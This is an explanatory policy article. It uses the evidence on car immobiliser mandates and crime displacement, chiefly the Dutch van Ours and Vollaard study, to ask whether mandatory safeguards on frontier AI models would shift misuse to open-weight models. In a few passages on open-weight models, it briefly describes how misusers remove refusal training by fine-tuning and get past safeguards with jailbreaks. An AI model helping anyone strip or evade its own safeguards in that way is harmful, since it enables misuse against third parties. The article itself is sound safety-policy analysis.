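# Car immobiliser mandates and AI safeguards: would mandatory protection of frontier models shift misuse to open-weight models?

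## Immobilisers, safeguards and displacement explained

An engine immobiliser is an electronic device that stops a car's engine from starting without the right coded key. From the late 1990s several governments required one in every new car, and researchers have since studied how thefts changed, both for cars with the device and for older cars without it. AI raises a similar question. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) add safeguards against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans, and a government could require these by law. But people can also download other models, remove their protections and run them in private. A mandate on frontier models might prevent misuse, or it might mostly shift misuse to downloadable models.

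### How an immobiliser works and where the law requires one

In a car without an immobiliser, turning the key closes a switch that connects a few wires. A thief who can reach those wires can start the engine without a key by connecting them by hand, first the ones that power the ignition and the fuel pump, then, for a moment, the one that runs the starter motor. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013), an economic study of car theft in the Netherlands, describes this method, known as hot-wiring, as popular among thieves before immobilisers arrived.

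An immobiliser stops a thief from starting a car's engine just by joining wires. The key carries a chip that gives out a code, and the immobiliser, when armed, blocks one of the car's control units until it receives the right code, as Transport Canada (2007) explained when it announced the Canadian rule. To steal the car, a thief must then get hold of the key, haul the car away on a truck or defeat the electronics, all of which take more time, risk or skill.

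The European Commission's *Commission Directive 95/56/EC* (1995) requires that nobody should be able to defeat a car's anti-theft lock "rapidly and without attracting attention", for example with cheap tools that are easy to hide. It does not require the lock to be unbreakable.

The same directive made the immobiliser compulsory in the European Union, for newly approved types of car from January 1997 and for every new car from 1 October 1998. Manufacturers began fitting the device before the deadline. Van Ours and Vollaard put the share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser at about 20 per cent in 1994 and 100 per cent in 1998. In Australia, the consolidated *Australian Design Rule 82/00 Engine Immobilisers* (Australian Government, 2022) requires immobilisers in passenger cars built on or after 1 July 2001. Canada followed on 1 September 2007 with a rule for new cars, vans, light trucks and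 SUVs. About 80 per cent of new vehicles sold there already had the device, so the mandate mainly added the last fifth. A proposal in the Canada Gazette (2025) would update that standard because the international rules behind it have changed.

The United States does not require immobilisers. The federal theft standard, published in the eCFR (the online federal regulations), requires that removing the key prevent normal starting and also block the steering, the car's forward movement under its own power, or both. Hot-wiring is not normal starting, so the first condition does not rule it out. An official of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) confirmed that the safety standards do not require immobilisers, according to NOLN's *NHTSA Won’t Recall Theft-Prone Kias and Hyundais* (2023). Manufacturers that fit them can, however, seek an exemption from a separate anti-theft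 rule, under NHTSA's *Exemption from Vehicle Theft Prevention Standard*. In December 2025, Hyundai and Kia agreed in a settlement to put immobilisers in all their future American cars, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Leads Multistate Settlement with Hyundai and Kia*.

All three mandates applied to new cars, so for years afterwards thieves could choose between protected and unprotected cars on the same streets. Parts of Australia and Canada also extended the requirement to cars already on the road.

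### Displacement and its opposite

A thief who meets an immobiliser may give up car theft, or may adapt and carry on offending. Criminologists call the second outcome displacement, in which a protective measure moves offending elsewhere instead of preventing it. The term does not cover newcomers who replace offenders who have stopped.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, part of a guide for police, lists five types of displacement. Target displacement is a move to a less protected target, such as an old car instead of a new one. Tactical displacement is a change of method against the same target. After the European mandate, for instance, thieves took car keys from showrooms, restaurant coats and changing rooms. Offence displacement is a change of crime, such as stealing motorcycles instead of cars. Spatial displacement is a move to another place, such as the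 next town. Temporal displacement is a change of time, such as stealing by day because guards patrol the car park at night.

Suppose thefts of protected cars fall by 100 and, as a result, thefts of unprotected cars rise by 50. The gross effect of the measure is 100 and its net effect is 50. Most arguments about displacement are arguments about the distance between those two numbers, though counting offences does not settle everything, because the displaced crime can be milder or worse than the one it replaces. Threatening a driver for the key is worse than hot-wiring an empty car. (Carjacking stayed very rare in the Netherlands, van Ours and Vollaard note.)

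Protection can also help unprotected targets, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. An immobiliser is not visible from outside the car, so a thief who cannot tell which cars have one may expect less from all of them. Van Ours and Vollaard suspect that this helped Dutch cars built just before the change, which looked much like the protected ones, but their data on those cars are too limited for a firm conclusion. It would not have helped an obviously older model. Peugeot phased out the 205 in 1998 and never fitted an immobiliser as standard, so a thief who knew cars could recognise one at a glance.

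How common is displacement in general? The best-known answer comes from Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, a review of 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. That means measures which make a crime harder or riskier to commit, as opposed to measures which try to change the people who commit it. Across more than 570 separate checks, displacement appeared in 26 per cent and diffusion in 27 per cent. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results by type:

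| Type | Checks | Displacement appeared | Diffusion appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

The 26 per cent is the share of checks that found displacement, not the share of prevented crime that moved elsewhere. Target displacement, the type that a mandate on new cars risks causing, turned up in a third of the checks for it, somewhat above the average.

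The review has less evidence on the size of displacement, because Guerette and Bowers could compare displaced crime with prevented crime in only 13 of the studies. Those 13 dealt with movement between places, not between kinds of target, and displacement in them tended to be smaller than the amount of crime prevented. An older Dutch review, summarised in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, found no displacement in 22 of 55 studies. In the other 33, the displaced crime never equalled the crime prevented. A separate review of 43 studies, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covered measures across larger areas and also found displacement uncommon.

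These figures are uncertain. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement, and that many of the original studies had designs too weak to support a firm conclusion. The evaluations are also biased towards missing real displacement, because offenders may move to a district that shares no data or to an offence that victims seldom report.

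### Hosted models, open-weight models and their safeguards

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training produces. The provider of a hosted model (also called a closed model) keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, change and run them. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by a period known as the capability lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put this lag at four to seven months for hacking skills.

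People have ordinary reasons to want open-weight models. A hospital or a small company can run one without sending data to anyone and adapt it to a narrow task. The developer cannot alter or withdraw copies that others hold, so these users can rely on the model not to change, but the developer also cannot withdraw it from someone who misuses it.

Several safeguards depend on the provider controlling the server that runs the model. On a hosted service, a filter, usually a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous material, can check the request before the main model answers and check the answer before the user sees it. The provider can also monitor how an account behaves over time, ban the user, tighten the filters after an attack, or take the model offline. AISI points out that a developer cannot apply such measures universally once the weights are public, since whoever runs a copy decides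 what else runs alongside it.

Other safeguards are built into the weights, so they remain in downloaded copies. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and it still works to some extent on a downloaded copy, but a person who holds the weights can often undo it easily, usually by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its second update, notes that people have already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. A more promising method is to filter dangerous subjects out of the training data so that the model never learns them. The same update describes this as more robust against misuse, but calls the techniques for open-weight models immature overall.

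Developers have been adding protection as their models improve. In the next edition of that international report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. They also write that most efforts to manage such risks are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to write some practices into law.

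### The comparison as an argument

The worry about displacement, for cars or for models, rests on three premises.

1. A mandate protects some targets.
2. Other targets, which would serve the offender nearly as well, stay unprotected.
3. Some of the offenders whom the protection stops can switch to the unprotected targets, and do.

If all three hold, the mandate loses part of its benefit, but not necessarily all of it. It would achieve almost nothing only if nearly every blocked offender switched and did as much harm afterwards, and the crime studies give little support for that. Van Ours and Vollaard found substantial displacement to older Dutch cars but still estimated a large net fall in theft.

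The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Criminologists have found that career criminals switch more readily than opportunists, and that offenders of every sort prefer targets and methods close to the ones they know. Displaced offenders are therefore most likely to make whatever change is easiest. A joyrider may take the older car across the road, and someone refused by one chatbot may try another.

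The closest published statement of this premise for AI is in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which the research group FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for safeguards. After tests showed wide differences between companies, it warns that terrorists and others stopped by one model "could potentially shop around for another one", which covers moves to other hosted models as well as to open-weight ones. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) addresses the second premise in discussing AI-generated sexual images of people who did not consent. It describes the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that there is little point in protecting new video generators if open ones are already in circulation. It replies that many perpetrators are minors with little skill, opportunists of a kind a criminologist would recognise, so making the tools less accessible prevents some abuse even though determined people get round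 the barriers.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison between immobiliser mandates and AI safeguards. The analogy still needs to be tested, and some parts of it fit better than others.

The new car corresponds to a frontier model under a mandate, and the immobiliser to the model's safeguards. Stealing the key corresponds to getting round those safeguards, for example by wording a request so that the model fails to refuse it (a jailbreak). But a thief wants the car itself, whereas someone misusing a model wants its help with something else. Safeguards also differ from an immobiliser, which protects its buyer's own property, because the victim of misuse is usually a third person who has never used the model.

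The open-weight model is the counterpart of the old car, but this is the loosest match in the analogy. Old cars are scarce and wear out, and once one is stolen the next thief must find another, whereas any number of people can use the same open-weight model because copying the weights costs almost nothing. Open-weight models also are not necessarily old, since developers keep releasing new ones. The European standard for car locks assumes a thief who is in a hurry and might attract attention, but someone who has downloaded the weights can work on defeating the protections at home for weeks, unobserved.

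Nobody keeps a register of those copies, either, and no authority has figures for downloaded models comparable to those for cars. The Dutch vehicle authority gave van Ours and Vollaard the make, model and year of every stolen car, along with counts of the cars on the road, and they used these to calculate how theft rates changed for cars with and without an immobiliser.

Thieves and misusers both range from bored teenagers to organised professionals, but they need different things to switch. Stealing an old car takes a skill that many thieves already had, whereas running an open-weight model takes hardware and some technical knowledge, or someone else who will supply them.

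The counterpart of a car theft is a harmful act that a model helped cause. Car owners notice a theft and usually report it, but the victim of a fraud or a cyberattack may never learn that a model was involved. Car thefts also cause roughly similar losses, within an order of magnitude or two, while misuse ranges from faking a photograph to attempting to build a biological weapon. If the few people who switch to open-weight models are also the most dangerous, even a little displacement could cancel much of the safeguards' benefit.

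## What the European immobiliser mandate did to car theft

The closest measurement of displacement after an immobiliser mandate comes from the Netherlands. In their 2013 working paper, van Ours and Vollaard estimated that immobilisers cut Dutch car theft by 46 to 50 per cent on average between 1995 and 2008, after allowing for thieves who turned to older cars. The version published in the Economic Journal, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the average fall at 40 per cent. The effect in the first few years, when most cars still had no immobiliser, is much harder to judge.

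### Why the mandate works as an experiment

Comparing car theft before and after 1998 would not reveal the immobiliser's effect. Dutch car theft had risen steeply in the first half of the 1990s, partly because of the fall of the Iron Curtain, and this surge may have prompted the mandate. If theft would then have fallen anyway, the immobiliser would appear more effective than it was. Comparing new cars with old ones in a single year would not isolate the effect either, because a car's age affects its risk of theft regardless of its security.

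Comparing cars with and without owner-bought security devices is also unreliable. People who expect theft are more likely to buy a device, so the protected cars may be the ones kept where theft is most common.

The European rule avoided that last problem because it depended on when a car was made, not on how likely it was to be stolen. Manufacturers fitted the immobiliser to every new car of a model from a certain date, however careful the buyer was. Economists call this a natural experiment, in which something outside the researcher's control determines who gets a treatment, for reasons largely unrelated to the outcome. A general rise or fall in theft would affect cars of every age, whereas the mandate changed only new ones.

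Other car security was improving at the same time, which could distort the comparison. Van Ours and Vollaard argue that it improved slowly. In Britain, the share of cars with central locking rose from 35 per cent in 1991 to 85 per cent in 2005, less than half the pace at which immobilisers spread through the Dutch fleet, and alarms spread more slowly still. Such gradual improvements should make theft rates fall gradually from one year of manufacture to the next, whereas the immobiliser should produce a sharp drop.

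Separate estimates for each year of manufacture show that cars with the immobiliser as standard had a theft rate at least 50 per cent below that of cars without it, and that the rate stayed roughly flat for the next ten years of manufacture. The drop looks slightly less abrupt than it was because ten of the 24 models in the study received the immobiliser part-way through a year, so the first "protected" year includes some unprotected cars.

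### From stolen cars to theft rates

The Dutch vehicle authority's theft records covered 1995 to 2008, but its counts of cars on the road covered only 2002 to 2008. Van Ours and Vollaard estimated the earlier counts by working backwards from the rate at which cars of each model and age left the fleet. Half of the study period therefore relies on estimated counts, including, for some models, every year before they got the device.

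The two sets of records also named cars differently. A Honda Civic might appear as an EC9, an ED2 or an EJ6, and matching such codes by hand took so much work that the study covers only 24 models. These are two city cars, five economy cars, eight compacts, seven mid-size cars and two executive cars, in rough proportion to sales. Those five segments made up 91 per cent of the Dutch market in 1998. The study leaves out sports cars, large luxury cars, SUVs and people carriers. It also leaves out models that gained an immobiliser during a major redesign, because the effects of the two changes could not be separated. The average theft rate in the sample matched the national one, at 0.4 per cent a year in 1995–1998.

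Each observation is a group of cars of one model and age in one calendar year, such as five-year-old Ford Escorts in 1999. The theft rate is the number stolen during the year divided by the average of the numbers on the road at the start and end of that year. Van Ours and Vollaard left out cars in their first year, cars over 14 years old and groups with fewer than 1,000 cars, which left 3,597 observations.

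The study uses a list from the insurer Allianz to date when each model got an immobiliser as standard. Thirteen models had one from 1995, and the other 11 got one between 1996 and 1998. Some earlier cars also had one, as a paid option or a later addition, but their share in used-car advertisements from 2012 was never above 10 per cent. These cars make the "unprotected" group slightly safer from theft than a group with no immobilisers would be, so the study, if anything, understates the effect of an immobiliser.

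### The regression

The main estimate comes from a regression, a calculation that separates the influence of several factors acting at once. In symbols it is:

ln y(t, a, m) = β · IMMO(t, a, m) + α(t) + α(a) + α(m) + α(c) + ε(t, a, m)

Here y is the theft rate in calendar year t for cars of age a and model m. IMMO is the share of those cars with a standard immobiliser, usually 0 or 1, and β is the effect to be estimated. The four α terms control for whatever is common to a calendar year, an age, a model or a year of manufacture (c, for cohort), and ε is what remains unexplained. For example, α(t) would capture a high theft rate across all cars in 2001, and α(m) would capture a lasting preference among thieves for Golfs.

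Although the mandate itself applied by year of manufacture, β can be estimated separately from the term for that year because manufacturers did not all switch at once. The Volkswagen Golf had the immobiliser as standard from 1995 and the Ford Escort only from 1998, so a 1996 Golf was protected and a 1996 Escort was not.

The regression uses the natural logarithm of the theft rate because theft rates vary widely between car models. Thieves took about 8 in every 1,000 Mercedes E-class cars a year and fewer than 1 in every 1,000 Toyota Corollas. With logarithms, β measures a proportional change in the theft rate, which is meaningful for both models.

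The estimated coefficient was −0.72, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's likely error) of 0.12. Van Ours and Vollaard describe this as a 72 per cent reduction, but a change in a logarithm approximates a percentage change only when it is small. The exact change is e^(−0.72) − 1, a fall of about 51 per cent. This is close to the difference in the raw averages, which were 3.89 thefts per 1,000 cars without the device and 1.87 with it.

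### How the study found displacement

The figure of −0.72 may overstate how much immobilisers reduced theft overall, because it mostly compares protected cars with unprotected ones on the same streets in the same years. If a thief passes over a new, protected car and steals an old, unprotected one instead, theft falls in the first group and rises in the second. Both changes widen the gap between the groups, but the total number of thefts stays the same.

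To separate the two, van Ours and Vollaard needed to know how often thieves stole unprotected cars before they had any reason to prefer them. Until 1998, for example, every standard-specification Escort was unprotected, so new Escorts gave thieves no reason to switch to old ones. From 1998 thieves could find both protected and unprotected Escorts. If thefts of 1993 Escorts were then higher than the cars' age and the general level of theft would predict, thieves were probably avoiding the new ones.

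The regression captures this with one more term, which equals 1 for unprotected cars in years when protected cars of the same model were on the market, and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient is the displacement effect. The working paper gives these estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

| Version of the regression | Protected cars | Unprotected cars after protected ones went on sale | Observations |
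|---|---|---|---|
| No displacement term | −0.72 (0.12) | not estimated | 3,597 |
| With displacement term | −0.46 (0.14) | +0.26 (0.13) | 3,597 |
| With displacement term, only cars built within about five years of the change | −0.42 (0.14) | +0.23 (0.13) | 2,465 |

The second row compares both groups with unprotected cars before the change. The coefficient of −0.46 for protected cars means their theft rate fell by about 37 per cent, and the coefficient of +0.26 for unprotected cars means theirs rose by about 30 per cent. The two coefficients differ by 0.72, the same as the single coefficient in the first row. More than a third of the gap between protected and unprotected cars therefore came from the rise in thefts of unprotected cars.

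(Van Ours and Vollaard call it "a little less than a third", but 0.26 is 36 per cent of 0.72. Even that is not the share of blocked thefts that moved, which also depends on how many cars there were of each kind.)

The displacement estimate is imprecise. Two standard errors either way give a range from 0 to +0.52, or from no displacement to a 68 per cent rise in thefts of unprotected cars. The estimate is statistically significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the usual 5 per cent. The estimate for protected cars is firmer, but its range is still wide, from a fall of 16 per cent to a fall of 52 per cent.

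The imprecision is partly due to how little data there is from before the models had immobilisers. The data begin in 1995, when 13 of the 24 models already had one. Of the other 11, four have one year of data from before the immobiliser, four have two and three have three. These 11 are mostly cheaper cars and don't include the Golf, the BMW 3-series or either of the executive models, so the study provides almost no evidence about where thieves of expensive cars went.

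The study probably misses some displacement for two further reasons. It tests for movement from new to old cars of the same model, but a thief who can't steal a 1996 Golf could take an Escort instead. The regression would count that theft as part of the normal level for Escorts "before" the change, which makes the later rise look smaller. The study also excludes cars over 14 years old, which are among the easiest to steal.

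### Why the headline figure is 50, 46 or 40 per cent

The 50 per cent comes from a graph of the 11 models with a "before" period. Cars with the immobiliser had a theft risk about 75 per cent below that of unprotected cars before the change, and the risk for unprotected cars rose by about 25 per cent afterwards. Van Ours and Vollaard subtract the second figure from the first. The result is rough because the two percentages apply to different groups of cars. If there is one unprotected car for every protected one, the net saving is 50 per cent per protected car, but the risk across both groups falls by only 25 per cent.

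The 46 per cent figure is the regression coefficient of −0.46 read as a percentage. The exact conversion is the 37 per cent fall given above. The coefficient compares protected cars with the period before protection, so it estimates how total theft would change if every car had the device and thieves kept treating protected cars as they did in these years.

The abstract of *The engine immobiliser* gives the 40 per cent figure without explaining the change. The conversion from logarithms may be part of the reason, since 40 per cent is close to 37 and would correspond to a coefficient of −0.51, but that is a guess. A British Home Office study by Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing criminal opportunity*, cites the journal article but still reports the working paper's 72 and 46 per cent. The published 40 per cent is the better figure to quote for the net effect, but the working paper's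 coefficients remain useful because they separate the two groups of cars.

### How the total depends on the share of cars equipped

Replacing nearly all the cars on the road takes about 25 years, so neither 37 nor 40 per cent describes what happened to Dutch car theft in a single year such as 1997. In the meantime, theft falls among protected cars and rises among unprotected ones, and whether total theft falls or rises depends on how many cars there are of each kind.

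Van Ours and Vollaard do not work this out, but their coefficients allow a simple calculation. Start from 1,000 thefts a year in a fleet without immobilisers, with every car at equal risk. If a share s of the fleet then has the device, and the two coefficients hold whatever that share is, the number of thefts becomes:

1,000 × [0.631 × s + 1.297 × (1 − s)]

The first number is e^(−0.46), the theft rate that remains for protected cars, and the second is e^(0.26), the raised rate for the others.

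| Share of cars equipped | Thefts of protected cars | Thefts of unprotected cars | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 1,167 | 1,230 | +23% |
| 25% | 158 | 973 | 1,131 | +13% |
| 45% | 284 | 713 | 997 | 0% |
| 50% | 316 | 648 | 964 | −4% |
| 80% | 505 | 259 | 764 | −24% |
| 90% | 568 | 130 | 698 | −30% |
| 100% | 631 | 0 | 631 | −37% |

On these assumptions, total theft is higher than it would have been without the mandate until about 45 per cent of cars have an immobiliser. Most of the benefit comes only as the last unprotected cars are scrapped.

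The Dutch record is consistent with a late benefit. Morgan and colleagues estimate that half of Dutch vehicles had an immobiliser by 2000. Recorded vehicle thefts fell by 5 per cent in the five years before that and by 44 per cent in the five years after. According to the table, going from half the fleet to 90 per cent, roughly the Dutch level by 2010, should have cut theft by about 28 per cent, but recorded thefts fell by 53 per cent between 2000 and 2010. Something else was reducing vehicle theft too, or immobilisers reduced it by more than the coefficients imply.

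The calculation is least reliable at coverage below 45 per cent. At 25 per cent coverage, it implies that the device prevents 92 thefts of protected cars and adds 223 thefts of unprotected ones. Displacement cannot produce that result if it only moves thefts from one car to another, because each blocked thief would have to steal more than two old cars in place of one new one. The problem is the assumption that the coefficients are constant. The +0.26 is an average over many years, but the calculation applies it in full as soon as the first protected car is sold. A few protected cars can divert only a few thieves, so the rise in thefts of old cars must start near zero.

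If instead a fixed fraction of the blocked thefts moved to older cars, total thefts would fall at every level of coverage, slightly at first and by more as immobilisers spread. That seems closer to how thieves would behave. The early benefit would still be small, as in the table, but the mandate would not initially increase thefts as it does there.

The coefficients could also change once old cars become scarce, because the remaining thieves may concentrate on the few that are left, give up, or learn to steal protected cars. Van Ours and Vollaard found no sign that thieves learned to steal protected cars in the first ten years, when only a minority seem to have changed their methods.

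It is also doubtful that unprotected cars and new cars start out with equal risk. Morgan and colleagues found that in Britain in 1996, cars registered in 1985 had the highest theft rate, well above the rate for 1988 cars, which also had no immobiliser. Thieves knew how to steal the older cars and could sell their parts. If unprotected cars start out with one and a half times the risk of new ones, the break-even point rises from 45 to about 55 per cent. The imprecision of the displacement estimate matters more. With the coefficient for protected cars held at −0.46, the break-even point could lie anywhere from zero, if there was no displacement, to 65 per cent.

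### Which thieves the immobiliser stopped

The average effect hides large differences between cheap and expensive cars. Van Ours and Vollaard ran the regression again with a separate coefficient for each segment of the market, keeping the displacement term (which came out at +0.28):

| Segment | Models | Coefficient (standard error) | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| City cars | 2 | −0.68 (0.18) | −49% |
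| Economy | 5 | −0.75 (0.25) | −53% |
| Compact | 8 | −0.34 (0.19) | −29% |
| Mid-size | 7 | −0.31 (0.18) | −27% |
| Executive | 2 | −0.16 (0.20) | −15% |

The effect for the two cheapest segments is about twice that for the others, and the difference is statistically significant. The estimate for executive cars is not distinguishable from zero, although they needed protection most. Before immobilisers became standard, thieves stole them about four times as often as city cars.

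Van Ours and Vollaard overstate the effect when they write that the risk for the cheapest cars fell "close to zero", since the coefficients for city and economy cars amount to a halving. Security Management's *Startonderbreker effectief tegen autodiefstal*, a Dutch trade report on the study, also overstates it, giving the reduction for small, cheap cars as more than 70 per cent. Both claims apparently come from reading logarithms as percentages.

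The proposed explanation is that different types of thief steal different cars. Police investigators told van Ours and Vollaard that immobilisers deterred opportunists most, such as joyriders or people without a way home after a night out. These thieves take cheap cars from the street and have no other plan if hot-wiring fails. A professional who steals a car to sell it or break it up for parts has a buyer waiting, so stealing the key first or bringing a truck is worth the effort.

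The segment results are consistent with this but do not prove it. The study has no data on the thieves, so the price of the car has to serve as a proxy for the type of thief. The results could also arise because expensive cars were more likely to have an immobiliser as an option before it became standard. That shrinks the measured difference between "unprotected" and "protected" executive cars, even if the device worked as well on them as on cheaper cars. The estimate for executive cars is also very imprecise because it covers only two models, and it ranges from a fall of 43 per cent to a rise of 27 per cent.

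Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a measure that makes a crime harder to commit. It also means that the fall in the number of thefts probably overstates the mandate's benefit a little. An executive car cost around €50,000 and a city car around €10,000, so if immobilisers mainly protected cheap cars, the total value of stolen cars fell by a smaller percentage than the number stolen.

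### What it cost, and whether thieves turned to motorcycles

Building in an immobiliser cost no more than €50 per car, according to the Dutch institute that certifies vehicle security. Van Ours and Vollaard assume that thieves would steal 0.5 per cent of cars a year without the device, that a car lasts 14.5 years and that the device lowers the risk of theft by 46 per cent. Each immobiliser then prevents 0.005 × 14.5 × 0.46, or about 0.033 thefts, so preventing one theft takes about 30 immobilisers and costs at most €1,500.

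The 2016 abstract gives 34 cars per prevented theft, or €1,700. The same assumptions yield that cost if the effect is 40 per cent, and about €1,900 if it is 37 per cent. Van Ours and Vollaard cite estimates of €5,000 to €12,000 for the social cost of a vehicle theft, so on any of these figures the mandate costs less than the thefts it prevents.

The calculation assumes each device provides the same benefit every year, so it doesn't account for the transition years, when owners of older cars faced a higher risk of theft and got nothing in return. Counting their losses would raise the cost per prevented theft, but the displacement estimate is too imprecise to determine by how much.

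Van Ours and Vollaard found little evidence that immobilisers benefit people other than the car's owner, which is the usual economic argument for a mandate. They suggest instead that buyers needed a law to get such a bargain because people tend to disregard rare losses. With a theft risk of about 1 in 200 a year, most owners never have a car stolen and do not think about theft until it happens to them. In a 2005 survey, almost 90 per cent of Dutch car owners had no security device beyond what came with the car.

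The study offers little evidence on whether car thieves moved to other crimes. Van Ours and Vollaard looked at motorcycle theft, the offence they considered most similar, and found that its rate had been falling since at least 1995. They conclude that any displacement to motorcycles was limited. That is reasonable, but motorcycle theft might have fallen faster if no car thieves had switched to it. They did not look at mopeds. In 2023, according to Stichting VbV's *Slim diefstalrisicomodel biedt verzekeraars nieuwe inzichten bij verzekeringsaanvragen*, mopeds accounted for 52 per cent of the 20,809 vehicles stolen in the Netherlands, passenger cars for 31 per cent and motorcycles for 7 per cent. Those shares cannot show what car thieves did in the late 1990s, but they suggest that motorcycle theft alone was a narrow test of displacement.

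## How coverage, visibility and workarounds changed displacement in vehicle theft

The Dutch immobiliser rule left older cars unprotected. Other governments made owners protect existing cars as well, or left the decision to manufacturers. Displacement depended on these choices, on whether thieves could tell which cars had a device, and on how soon they found a way round it.

### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

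The clearest contrast in coverage is between how West Germany and Britain introduced the steering lock, an older device than the immobiliser. It stops the wheel from turning without the key, so a thief who hot-wires the engine still cannot drive away. West Germany required an anti-theft device on new cars and motorcycles from July 1961, and manufacturers chose the steering lock. Owners of existing vehicles had until the end of June 1962 to fit one. In Britain, the Home Office and the motor industry agreed on locks for new models from January 1970 and for all new cars from January 1971. Older cars were exempt.

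Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, compared how vehicle thefts changed in West Germany and Britain with the introduction of steering column locks. West German thefts were 20 per cent lower in 1963 than in 1960 and stayed near that level until the end of the decade, although the number of vehicles was growing. British thefts were 42 per cent higher in 1973 than in 1969, the last year before the locks.

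An influential Home Office study by Mayhew and others in 1976 put the fall in German car theft at 63 per cent. Webb explains that this figure is wrong because the 1960 total included motorcycles and the 1963 total did not. German police did not count car thefts separately before 1963, so the immediate effect on cars alone is unknown.

British thieves turned to older cars. The 1976 study found that new cars made up 20.9 per cent of stolen vehicles in 1969 but only 5.1 per cent in 1973, while the risk for cars without a steering column lock nearly doubled. *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft* (Mayhew, Clarke and Hough, 1980) says the study's sample came from London's Metropolitan Police District. Only 37 per cent of London's cars had a lock by 1973, so thieves could still find many without one.

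Car theft was rising anyway, so displacement need not explain all of that doubling. Thefts from vehicles offer a rough check, because steering locks don't prevent them. In England and Wales, thefts of vehicles and thefts from vehicles ran at similar levels from 1968 to 1980, which suggests that the locks did little to reduce total vehicle theft in those years. The two diverged after 1980, when researchers expected about 81 per cent of London's cars to have a lock. By 1990 thefts from vehicles had doubled, from 154 to 319 per 10,000 vehicles, while thefts of vehicles had risen by only a fifth, from 169 to 204. Part of that gap arose because car radios became more tempting and victims reported more of the thefts from vehicles.

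West German thieves had no unprotected cars to switch to, but some mopeds were unprotected because the rule exempted machines that could not reach 25 km/h. By 1980, mopeds and motorcycles accounted for 70 per cent of vehicle thefts. Webb considers displacement a possible cause. Another is that the lock works badly on two-wheelers, which a thief can move without starting them. The 20 per cent fall in thefts by 1963 is also evidence against a large immediate shift, because it includes mopeds and motorcycles.

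After a helmet law made motorcycles harder to steal in the 1980s, Webb saw no sign that thieves went back to cars. He takes this as support for the idea that protecting every car at once had destroyed a youth culture of car theft. Morgan and colleagues, summarising another study of the law, report some displacement to cars, though much less than the fall in motorcycle theft.

Besides the difference in coverage, West Germany tested lock designs centrally and Britain did not. According to a 1971 police report, London traffic officers could defeat many of the British locks. Poor locks could help explain why British theft kept rising, but not why thieves avoided the new cars.

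### How quickly protection spread

Immobilisers allow a wider comparison, because they reached half of all vehicles at different times in different countries. Morgan and colleagues estimated when each country passed that point and compared recorded vehicle thefts in the five years before and after. The Dutch figures, given earlier, follow the same pattern as these:

| Country | Mandate for new cars | Half of vehicles equipped | Thefts, five years before | Thefts, five years after |
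|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 1998 | 2000 | −33% | −41% |
| Scotland | 1998 | 2000 | −31% | −35% |
| Sweden | 1998 | 2000 | +9% | −39% |
| Australia | 2001 | 2000 | +9% | −46% |
| United States | none | 2006 | −2% | −34% |
| Canada | 2007 | 2006 | −6% | −46% |

Thefts fell by at least a third everywhere after the halfway point, regardless of the earlier trend. Both the spread of immobilisers and the fall in thefts came about six years later in the United States and Canada than in the other countries, which makes a shared international cause less likely.

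However, the comparison has no control group, and the coverage dates are estimates. In England and Wales, vehicle theft began falling in 1993, when fewer than 5 per cent of vehicles had an immobiliser, and burglary fell at about the same time. Morgan and colleagues tentatively credit immobilisers with between a quarter and a half of the fall in vehicle theft in England and Wales.

With mobile phones, protection spread within months. In 2013 Apple added a lock to the iPhone's operating system that stops a thief from reactivating a stolen phone. Almost 80 per cent of iPhones had the new software within three months. Thefts from the person in England and Wales had risen by 7 per cent in the year before the launch and fell by 24 per cent in the year after. Morgan and colleagues found little change in the trend for most other types of theft.

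### Retrofitting in Western Australia and Winnipeg

Adding an immobiliser to an existing car is harder than updating a phone. In 1996, Western Australia's theft rate was about a fifth above the national average. The state first tried to persuade owners to fit immobilisers, offering them $30 towards the cost from 1997. Take-up was declining by 1999, and from July of that year the state required an approved immobiliser in every new passenger car and in any second-hand car under 25 years old when it changed hands.

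Potter and Thomas (2001), in *Engine Immobilisers*, used registration records to follow the effect. During 2000 the number of vehicles without an immobiliser fell by 21 per cent, from about 840,000 to 662,000. On their figures the share with one rose from 28 to 44 per cent in a single year. They also calculated theft rates for 2000:

| Vehicles in Western Australia | Thefts per 10,000 | Average age in years |
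|---|---|---|
| No immobiliser | 109.9 | 15.6 |
| Approved immobiliser fitted because of the law | 73.8 | 14.9 |
| Factory immobiliser below the Australian standard | 46.1 | 5.4 |
| Factory immobiliser meeting the standard | 28.7 | 1.7 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because the cars were of similar age. The retrofitted cars had a theft rate 33 per cent lower than the cars counted as unprotected. The real benefit may be larger, since Potter and Thomas had no record of devices that owners had fitted voluntarily and counted those cars as unprotected. However, they also found press reports of faulty installation in older cars.

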